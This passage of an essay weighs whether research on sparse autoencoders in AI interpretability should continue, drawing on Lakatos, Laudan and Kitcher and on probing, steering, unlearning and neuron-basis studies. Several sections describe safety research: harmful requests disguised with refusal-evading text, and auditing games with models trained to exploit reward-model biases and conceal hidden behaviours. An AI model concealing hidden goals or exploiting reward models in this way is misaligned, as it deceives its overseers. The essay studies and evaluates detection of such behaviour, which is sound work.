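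In March 2025, a laboratory head deciding about SAEs was in the position of the foundation rather than the scientist. The head could have taken two rules from Lakatos's reply: SAE researchers must publish their bad results, which they were already doing, and a laboratory should stop paying for a degenerating programme. The second rule provides a kind of stopping point, but without a date, because it depends on the verdict that a programme is degenerating, which Feyerabend said nobody could date. It also didn't clearly apply yet, since SAE research had failed as a way of building detectors but not as a theory of how models represent concepts. The right of appeal is the most practical part of the reply. For instance, an SAE team facing closure could have argued that detecting harmful intent was a poor test of a method whose main advantage is that it needs no labels.

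Refusing to fund research is also harsher now than it was in 1971. A theorist without a grant could carry on with pencil and paper, but a researcher who wants to train an SAE with millions of latents on a company's best model needs the company's computers and its permission to record the model's activations. Outsiders can train smaller SAEs on models whose weights are public, but for the company's own models, the funding decision usually determines whether anyone does the work.

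### Feyerabend's answer: institutions decide what reason could not

Feyerabend thought that Lakatos wanted to allow scientists to continue with a degenerating programme and also to stop them. In Motterlini's dialogue he compares the rule of honesty to a law that lets a thief steal as much as he likes, and has the police praise him, as long as he admits it. Such a law wouldn't stop anyone. But Lakatos also calls on editors and foundations, which makes it very hard to go on with a degenerating programme even though no argument has shown that going on is irrational. On Feyerabend's view, pressure from institutions then stops scientists when the standards could not, and the standards make that pressure look like reason.

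The objection is partly unfair, because a foundation can refuse a scientist money without showing that the scientist is irrational. If ten people each propose a sensible gamble and a funder can afford only three, the seven who get nothing have not been foolish. DeepMind's team could likewise give SAEs lower priority without believing that anyone who kept working on them was making a mistake.

But Lakatos told foundations in general to refuse funding, and if they all did, the programme would never have the money to produce results that could prove them wrong. His advice to editors is worse, because publishing a paper costs very little compared with three years of salaries, and an editor who rejects work from unpopular programmes hides the evidence that others need to judge those programmes. The objection is also a useful warning for laboratory heads. A head who closes an SAE team because other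 projects look better should tell the team that, and should not present the decision as a verdict from the philosophy of science.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry reports that Lakatos saw drafts of Feyerabend's argument over the last six years of his life. His surviving letters contain joking threats to take Feyerabend to pieces, but no developed answer.

### Laudan: working on a theory without believing it

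The American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it because it is promising, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He thought scientists should accept whichever research tradition has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it is still far behind.

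Suppose one tradition has solved fifty problems and solves one more each year, while another has solved eight and solves four more each year. On Laudan's view, a scientist should accept the first and has good reason to work on the second. This explains how a young programme can be worth working on before it is worth accepting. It also gives a reason to stop working on a programme once it progresses more slowly than its rivals.

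Under Laudan's distinction, the loss to linear probes is a very good reason not to use SAEs to monitor a product for harmful requests, which would be a kind of acceptance. The loss bears less directly on whether to keep working on SAEs, which depends on how fast they were improving.

Not every solved problem should count in a programme's favour. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a complaint that Lakatos made in 1968 about Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories. Each attempt led to smaller problems, he solved some of them, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos thought that Carnap's programme was mostly solving problems of its own making. Shrinkage and dead latents are problems of this sort, since no one would have them without SAEs. A better sparsity penalty may be necessary for progress,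 but it should not count as a solved problem until it helps to answer a question that people had before they built the SAE.

The rate also depends on when one starts counting. A laboratory head counting from October 2023 would have seen the method go from a tiny model to a commercial one in seven months, which is fast. Someone counting only from the summer of 2024 would have seen a lot of work on better designs, followed by a disappointing practical test. Laudan's rule might have favoured staying on the longer count and leaving on the shorter one. Feyerabend's question therefore arises again, since a team whose rate has dropped can always ask the head to look at a longer period. Laudan's rule is still useful, because the head can ask the team which of the original questions they answered in the last year and which they expect to answer in the next, rather than argue about whether SAEs are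 dead.

### Musgrave: advice for a community

Alan Musgrave, who had edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, took up Feyerabend's dilemma in 1976. He thought Lakatos had been wrong to stop giving advice, and that the advice should be addressed to the scientific community instead of the individual. A community can put most of its effort into the progressive programme while a few people continue the degenerating one. The community can then still use the standards without anyone having to call those few irrational.

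The advice also has to assume that a programme's past success is some guide to its future. Lakatos saw that Popper's philosophy lacked this assumption and asked him to add a "whiff" of inductivism. In Motterlini's dialogue, Lakatos uses the same assumption to recommend giving the more successful programme most, but not all, of the resources. The environmental programme's recovery shows that the assumption sometimes fails, but a community will still do better by following it if it is right more often than chance.

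*Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978), a discussion note in *Philosophy of Science*, objects to the deductive argument by which Musgrave tried to show that a methodology must give advice, but doesn't defend the opposite view. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, which Musgrave co-wrote, mentions his 1976 attempt but still calls the dilemma an open problem.

Musgrave's advice doesn't apply directly to someone running a laboratory, who is neither a lone scientist nor the whole community. In March 2025 Anthropic was investing in SAEs, so DeepMind's head could reasonably have thought that the community would keep up a decent effort even if DeepMind stopped its own work. But this reasoning is dangerous if every laboratory uses it, because each may leave the work to the others. A head who relies on it should find out who is actually continuing, and check again a year later.

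Musgrave therefore gives a struggling programme a smaller share of effort but doesn't set a point at which work on it should stop. He also doesn't specify how small that share should be, since both 60% and 99% count as "most".

### Kitcher and Strevens: how large a share

Philip Kitcher's "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) treats this as something one can calculate. If each scientist works on the method most likely to succeed, they may all choose the same one, and the community will have nothing to fall back on if that method fails. Each extra person working on a method usually helps less than the one before, so the community often does better if some scientists work on the method that looks worse.

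Here is an invented example with six researchers. Method A can succeed with a probability of at most 60%, and method B with a probability of at most 30%. Each extra person halves the distance to that ceiling, so that with n people the chances are:

A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the possible splits include these:

| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
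|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 59.1% | 0% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 58.1% | 15.0% | 64.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 56.3% | 22.5% | 66.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 52.5% | 26.3% | 65.0% |
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 29.5% | 29.5% |

The best split has two of the six researchers working on B, the worse method. Even if all six agree that A is twice as promising, it would be a mistake for all of them to work on A.

The calculation can also give a stopping point. The sixth person on A adds less than one percentage point. If B's ceiling fell below about 4.5%, even the first person on B would add less than the sixth adds to A, so the best number of people for B would be zero. A laboratory can therefore have a good reason to leave a programme completely while believing that it might recover, which Feyerabend's dilemma seemed to rule out. But nobody knew the ceiling for SAEs in March 2025, and people who disagreed about SAEs would have used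 different numbers.

Dividing a team between two methods gives little protection if both are likely to fail for the same reason. Two SAE designs that differ only in their sparsity penalty, for example, will probably both fail if concepts are not directions. Even SAEs and linear probes share the assumption that concepts are directions.

Kitcher also asked how a community could reach a good split with no one in charge. He suggested that ambition might help, because a scientist who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded field. Michael Strevens developed this idea in "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and Strevens argued that this custom is sensible because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. A laboratory that expected to come second on SAEs would therefore have had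 a reason to work on something else. The argument is weaker for safety research than for a race to a single discovery, because laboratories need to check one another's claims, and a company may need people who can use a competitor's method on its own models.

The table also assumes that the first person on a method helps the most, which matters for DeepMind. Suppose instead that B cannot succeed with fewer than three people, because the work needs someone to train the SAEs, someone to interpret them and someone to run the comparisons. Putting one person on B then lowers the overall chance of success from 59.1% to 58.1%, and putting two on it lowers the chance to 56.3%. Three people raise it to 65.0%. The laboratory should therefore assign three people or none, because a smaller team is worse than closing the project. Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving fundamental SAE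 research a lower priority. This was a sensible compromise if a few people could still make progress or if other laboratories had enough people working on it. If neither was true, it was closer to a slow closure, and a lack of results from the few people left would have been poor evidence that the method had failed.

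## Working out what the failed tests count against

Before Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority, SAEs had done badly on a test the team designed and on several tests by other researchers. A bad score may mean that the SAE failed to find the concepts a model uses, or that the test was one even a perfect SAE would fail. Lakatos's case for patience is much stronger if the tests were unsuitable.

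### DeepMind's probing experiment

Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard safety problems, they should already let researchers do something useful that other methods couldn't easily do. The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied.

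The team didn't expect SAEs to beat linear probes on requests like those in the training data, because a linear probe learns directly from labelled examples. But they thought SAEs might win on out-of-distribution data, which differ in kind from the training data. A linear probe can use every number in a layer's activations, so it can pick up many accidental patterns. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter most, such as danger or violence, which should still be present in unfamiliar requests.

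The probes read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a publicly released Google chat model with 9 billion parameters. The training requests came from existing collections of harmful and harmless prompts. To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with text that people use to get past a model's refusals. They also put some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution requests came mostly from other collections and used disguises absent from the training data. The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

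The team scored each probe by the probability that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples.

Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on the training examples and on new requests of the same kind. They did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

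They then checked whether the test had been fair to SAEs. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that DeepMind had trained on ordinary text rather than conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations did no better, and neither did adding the test's own training requests to the data.

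The linear probe benefited in one respect from the SAEs it was compared with. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed differences of this kind before running the comparison. Otherwise the linear probe might have relied on them and done worse on unfamiliar requests.

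### Probing, steering and unlearning elsewhere

Smith and colleagues wrote that this experiment alone would not have made them change course. They also had three other sets of results in mind.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with simpler classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE probes did better on 2.2% of them. The researchers also found no overall benefit with very few examples, unbalanced examples or wrong labels, conditions they thought would favour SAEs.

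On eight of the tasks, the researchers tested the probes on data that differed in kind from the training data, and linear probes generally did better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who had seen only English examples would have wrongly described this latent as "mentions of living rooms".

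Kantamneni and colleagues also explained why a team at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. The Anthropic team had combined information from the whole text instead of using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their SAE probes the whole text but gave linear probes only the last token, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also use the whole text.

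The second set of results was about steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. Wu and colleagues' benchmark *AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a model work a chosen concept into its answers. Another model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that includes the concept but gets 0 for following the instruction scores 0 overall. Asking the model to include the concept worked better than turning up an SAE latent, and so did fine-tuning. The benchmark also has a detection test covering 500 concepts, in which four baselines beat the SAE.

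*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reversed the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to identify what each latent represented, and they chose a separate steering strength for each one, where Wu and colleagues had used a single strength for all. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, though prompting was still better. But they kept only the best matches between latents and topics, so they showed that some latents steer well without showing that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept a developer needs. Their method also requires labels, so it loses the SAE's main advantage of not needing them.

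The third was about unlearning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two models with about 2 billion parameters each. Changing a single latent could remove some of it with few side effects. Removing several topics at once meant changing several latents, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. Setting the latents to zero did not work, so the researchers had to push them to negative values, which an SAE never produces. If the latents had captured everything the model used to recall these facts, setting them to zero should have been enough.

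### Checking the measurements

SAE developers can't look up a model's true concepts, so they use substitute measures, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations and how readable its latents are. In 2026, three groups tested how informative these measures are.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, formed by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough in principle to match every direction. When some directions were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of the designs found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all the directions were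 equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while a similar design, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200.

The researchers built superposition into the data for this experiment, so the result can't count against superposition, but it does count against particular SAE designs. It also shows that good reconstruction proves little, since 71% is about as good as the at least 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for their SAEs on a commercial model.

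Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models. They trained some SAEs normally and others whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The constrained SAEs did nearly as well on standard tests:

| Test | Constrained SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How readable the latents are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

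These results don't show that SAEs are no better than random. "Close" here meant a cosine of at least 0.8, which lets a direction move up to about 37 degrees. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a layer with more than two thousand dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. When the researchers didn't let the directions move at all, the SAEs did much worse at reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85) and editing (about 0.6 against 0.73), although they still matched normal SAEs at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

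The findings do weaken the support the programme gets from one of its few confirmed predictions, that SAEs would produce readable latents on a commercial model. If an SAE can produce them while staying close to its random initialisation, the test was easier to pass than it seemed.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the set of tests that researchers normally use to compare SAE designs, and found that two of the tests can give an SAE lower scores the longer it trains. Chanin also trained four closely related SAEs, each from three random starts, and found that only 7 of 34 measures reliably told them apart. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other tests was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, so noise is not a good explanation for the SAEs' poor results on those tasks.

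Chanin's results also make it harder to apply Laudan's rule, which depends on how fast a programme is progressing. Researchers published many new SAE designs in 2024, and each seemed to improve on earlier ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement in probing that was not statistically significant. In March 2025, a laboratory head could not have relied on the benchmarks to judge how fast SAEs were improving.

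In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE finds the same latents when it has more data by comparing SAEs trained on smaller amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, only 2% of the latents had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAE's scores for reconstruction and concept detection had hardly changed. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that even SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different latents if they start from different random numbers.

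The instability of some latents between training runs may not matter much to someone who wants a detector. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which the unstable latents carried little information and fell into the same small groups each time, as if each SAE had split the same content differently. But the instability is a serious problem for anyone claiming that a model contains no deception because none appears in the SAE's list of latents. If two training runs produce different lists, at least one of them is incomplete or wrong.

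### Would a perfect SAE have lost too?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that DeepMind's experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and did not really test SAEs. He thought that even if an SAE broke a model's activations into understandable concepts perfectly, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary linear probe.

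A probe on the latents of a perfect SAE could still do worse than a linear probe. Suppose a model has a separate concept for each of fifty kinds of harm, and an SAE has a flawless latent for each one. The training data contain many examples of each of twenty kinds and a few of each of the other thirty. A probe limited to twenty latents will pick the twenty common kinds, while a linear probe can give some weight to all fifty. If all fifty kinds are equally common in the test data, the probe on the latents will miss 60% of the harmful requests, and the linear probe may catch nearly all.

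Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point in their post, writing that they had become much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. Kantamneni and colleagues also wrote that the true concepts might help a probe only a little.

Marks was responding to Neel Nanda, who co-wrote DeepMind's post. Nanda had argued that people had hoped for a crisp and complete list of concepts, and that such a list should have done better than this. Nanda replied that he would have been happy if SAEs had come a close second. He thought the size of the gap meant that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad. He added that his team disagreed about how much this one experiment should count. He had changed his own mind because of several failed applications, the defects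 researchers kept finding in SAEs, and the difficulty of finding good uses for them.

The size of the gap is a weak argument, because the perfect SAE in the example also loses by a lot. Other parts of DeepMind's experiment are better evidence against Marks's objection. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The objection doesn't apply to these probes, because they could use all the latents at once. They still scored 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe on the out-of-distribution requests, ranking about one pair of requests in twenty wrongly instead of about one in a thousand, whereas probes on a perfect SAE's reconstructions would have lost nothing. Fine-tuning changed the SAEs but not the task, and it closed about half the gap for probes on latents, so roughly half of the original shortfall came from faults in those particular SAEs.

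Smith and colleagues suggested four explanations, and guessed that several were true at once. They differ a good deal in what they would count against:

| Possible explanation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | The team's prediction, or the hope that a model's own concepts are the ones people need |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form | The SAE algorithm |
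| The SAE's list leaves out some of the relevant concepts | The SAE algorithm |
| The SAE has latents for accidental patterns too, and the probe picked those | The way the team chose latents |

The lower score on reconstructions shows that the SAE lost or distorted something. Marks's objection applies to the part of the remaining gap that comes from the nature of harmful intent, but nobody has shown how large that part is. A commenter on the post suggested avoiding the problem by testing whether latents can predict what the model itself will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. An SAE is supposed to find the model's concepts, which may not match the ones people use to label data.

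Marks also thought that some of the bad news was about interpretability in general, because if a simple method does a job as well as an SAE, people need interpretability less than they thought. He counted linear probes among the simple methods, because someone who uses a probe only as a classifier never looks at what it has found. Sharkey and colleagues count probes as interpretability, but this is mostly a disagreement about the word. Either way, developers have learned that they can detect harmful requests very well without understanding how the model represents them. Arthur Conmy, another DeepMind author, said he had lowered his opinion of interpretability more broadly and still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

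### Evidence in favour of SAEs

DeepMind's question-mark latent is one of several SAE latents that have revealed a problem in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. Another latent led them to notice that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text usually ended with a full stop and the human text with a space.

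They then showed that an ordinary linear classifier could have led them to both discoveries, for example if they had run it on a large amount of other text and looked at what it responded to most, so SAEs weren't necessary. But it's easier to find something with a simple method when you already know it's there, and Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed their question marks if they had used only linear probes.

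The same difficulty arises with the best-known success for SAEs, an auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in early 2025. They trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams who knew none of this then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

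| Team | What it could use | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internals, SAEs and the training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | The model's internals, SAEs and the training data | 31 |
| 3 | The model's internals and the training data, but no SAEs | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model | None after more than 70 |

Team 1's time is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because the organisers had originally planned a single team with SAEs. One of its researchers found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the others had started work, and the organisers then put this person and anyone who had seen the solution on a separate team. So the 90 minutes is the time of the fastest person in a larger group, and the rest of that group took longer than the team without SAEs. Team 4 had no training data, so its failure doesn't show that SAEs were necessary.

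After the game, the organisers tried a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. When they searched for the sentence that had led Team 1's researcher to the right latent, one of the invented documents ranked 20th, although only 1 in 10,000 documents in the collection was invented. Marks, who had helped to run the game, later gave this as a reason to be less impressed by what the SAEs had done. But the people running the search already knew the answer. SAEs also worked in some cases where the search failed, such as when the researchers started from an example of the odd behaviour rather than a description. The game shows that SAEs can help with an audit, but it doesn't show that they work better than simpler methods.

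A single game with four teams can't settle much more than that. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the model so that others could test their methods on it. A larger study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of several tools. It found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without needing access to the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model.

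The SAEs did help in particular cases. One model was biased against the regulation of AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16 by chatting and in 8 out of 16 with SAEs. With each of three other tools, it did so in 14 or 15. When the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE pointed to latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have got more out of the SAEs. The company Goodfire had also already released these SAEs for the original model, whereas the teams in the auditing game trained theirs on data that included the invented documents, which may have given those SAEs a better chance of learning the relevant latents.

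### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) attribute the mixed results to differences in the task. In the tests that SAEs failed, researchers named a concept in advance and then tried to detect, add or remove it. SAEs did better when researchers wanted to find out which concepts mattered. In one such project, Movva and others used SAEs to look for features of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the alternatives they tried, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. In another, researchers at Anthropic applied a related method to a model writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had begun the line that ended with "rabbit", which suggested that it planned its rhymes.

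Peng and colleagues give a good reason for the difference. Suppose a latent responds to only half of the headlines about protests. It would make a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to suspect that protests attract readers. The researcher can then label the headlines for protests and test the idea without relying on the latent. Peng and colleagues also point out that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so a probe on those activations should have an advantage.

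Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the results were in, which is a worry because Lakatos distrusted explanations that only accommodate known failures. But discovery was already an aim in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues hoped to find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. The distinction also leads to a falsifiable prediction that SAEs should beat other methods when nobody has named the concept. Peng and colleagues listed auditing among the promising uses. SAEs mostly did badly on AuditBench, which was a fair test of that use because the agent didn't know what it was looking for. There is some evidence for the prediction from the study of headlines and some against it from auditing.

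Marks described an intermediate use, in which people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolate it. He and his colleagues had studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. They removed the latents that looked related to gender, without needing any examples that went against the correlation between gender and profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he had thought. He still expected most of interpretability's value to come from problems like this, and only about 35% from finding problems that nobody had anticipated.

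### Which results are independent

The bad results of 2024 and early 2025 are less independent than they look. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both DeepMind's post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Conmy worked on both the post and the unlearning paper. Both probing studies used Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model from Meta. *AxBench* came from a separate group, but it also used a Gemma model and Gemma Scope. Above all, all these tests began with a concept that people had named in advance.

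Overlap like this can greatly change what someone should conclude. Suppose someone starts at even odds that SAEs are a poor method rather than a good one, and each of three bad results is twice as likely if they are poor as if they are good. If the results are independent, the odds that SAEs are a poor method become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three have the same cause, they count as one result, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. The true figure for probing, steering and unlearning is probably in between.

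The studies from 2026 add more, because they don't share the main flaw. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data and Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of latents didn't depend on anyone's choice of a useful concept, and AuditBench gave SAEs the kind of task that was supposed to suit them. All three went badly for SAEs. They bear on different things, however, and so do the earlier results:

| Result | What it counts against | Main reservation |
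|---|---|---|
| Probes on reconstructions did worse at detecting harmful intent | The SAE algorithm | Fine-tuning reduced the loss slightly |
| Three of four designs missed over 90% of the known directions | The SAE algorithm | TopK did much better |
| Other methods were better at steering and unlearning | The SAE algorithm | Choosing latents more carefully improved steering a lot |
| Constrained SAEs did nearly as well on standard tests | The evidence for dictionary learning | The researchers didn't test transcoders or crosscoders |
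| SAEs trained on more data had different latents | Dictionary learning as a route to ambitious reverse-engineering | The unstable latents may carry little information |
| Simpler methods did as well or better at detection and auditing | The practical need for interpretability | Some count linear probes as interpretability |

The evidence against the algorithm is good, and Lakatos would tell researchers to respond to it by changing the protective belt. TopK's success on the artificial data suggests that such changes can matter. For dictionary learning as a whole, the new results mostly remove reasons for confidence. They show that readable latents and good reconstructions were weaker evidence than its supporters had thought, but they don't show that concepts aren't directions.

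The failed tests count against ambitious reverse-engineering only to the extent that it depends on dictionary learning for a complete list of concepts. Nobody in these studies tested another way of getting such a list. As for the field as a whole, linear probes, text search and well-chosen prompts have done well on models that are fairly easy to examine. Another participant in the exchange with Marks agreed that such methods can often explain a model's behaviour today, but thought they might plausibly stop being enough as models change.

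## Checking whether a better rival exists

Before giving up on SAEs, Lakatos would have wanted a rival that explained their successes and predicted new facts. Bad test results alone would not have been enough. Linear probes don't meet that standard, but by the end of 2026 there were more serious candidates. The oldest of these, reading the model's own neurons, attracted the most attention.

### The list a model already has

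Bricken and colleagues justified their 2023 SAE by saying that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". If they were wrong about that, the main reason for training SAEs disappears.

Each layer of neurons adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which the model passes from layer to layer. Neuron i has an activation aᵢ and a fixed direction wᵢ, and the layer as a whole adds:

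m = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ

In most current models aᵢ can be negative, and when it is, the neuron subtracts its direction. An SAE rebuilds activations with the same kind of sum, but always leaves some error. The sum over neurons is exact, and it uses directions the model itself learned.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons could be used to find circuits, a job that researchers had given to SAEs. A circuit is the small part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. They chose subject-verb agreement as the behaviour. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

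They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron affects this preference. They then kept the most important neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured on 40 new pairs how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (p_circuit − p_none) / (p_model − p_none)

Here p is the strength of the preference for the right verb, and p_none is its value when every neuron is set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.8 and the averaged model 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 95%. The researchers also removed only the circuit, to check that hardly any preference remained.

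In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, a circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. This counts a neuron once for each word position at which it matters. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers looked for neuron circuits in the sum m, which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. Using the separate activations aᵢ made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

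Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known result from Anthropic, whose researchers had used a relative of the SAE to trace how a model finds the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora's team found small sets of neurons that handled the middle step, from city to state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them.

This goes a good way towards meeting the first half of Lakatos's requirement, since neurons matched SAEs and related methods on tasks that others had chosen to show what those methods could do. It does less to meet the second half, because researchers already knew roughly what they would find.

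### Are the neurons readable?

Even when a behaviour depends on only 200 neurons, people may not be able to say what each one does. Cammarata, who helped find the field's original example of superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that they usually can. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had scored the median neuron in their tiny model 0 out of 14 for readability.

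Cammarata thinks most neurons that look mixed began by detecting one thing and grew to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected several unrelated things.

If superposition is right, a network that is short of neurons should pack unrelated concepts into the same ones, whereas under Cammarata's explanation each neuron should cover a broader version of a single concept, such as cars in general instead of a particular kind of car. Cammarata retrained Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, with newer architectural improvements and at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The neurons in the smaller versions were broader but still readable.

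By Lakatos's standard this is the best evidence in the essay, because no one would have expected it from superposition. But it comes from image models, and it depends on what one counts as related. One neuron in Inception v1 responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now says that it detects a V shape they share. He may well be right, but people can find a similarity between almost any two things once they have seen them together. The evidence would be more convincing if someone stopped training halfway, predicted which meaning a neuron would add next, and finished training to check the prediction.

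Goodfire published firmer numbers on November 10 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (about 8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

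AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron responds to. Using only the description, another model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the description were wrong. The descriptions also let a model distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random passages with 95% accuracy.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and the model is right about 95% of the passages on which it fires and 95% of those on which it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the model will pick 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, but also about 5,000 on which it doesn't. A description with this accuracy is roughly right but far too broad.

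### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published two posts on November 23 that examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" to the output both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels. If we ignore its output, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics.

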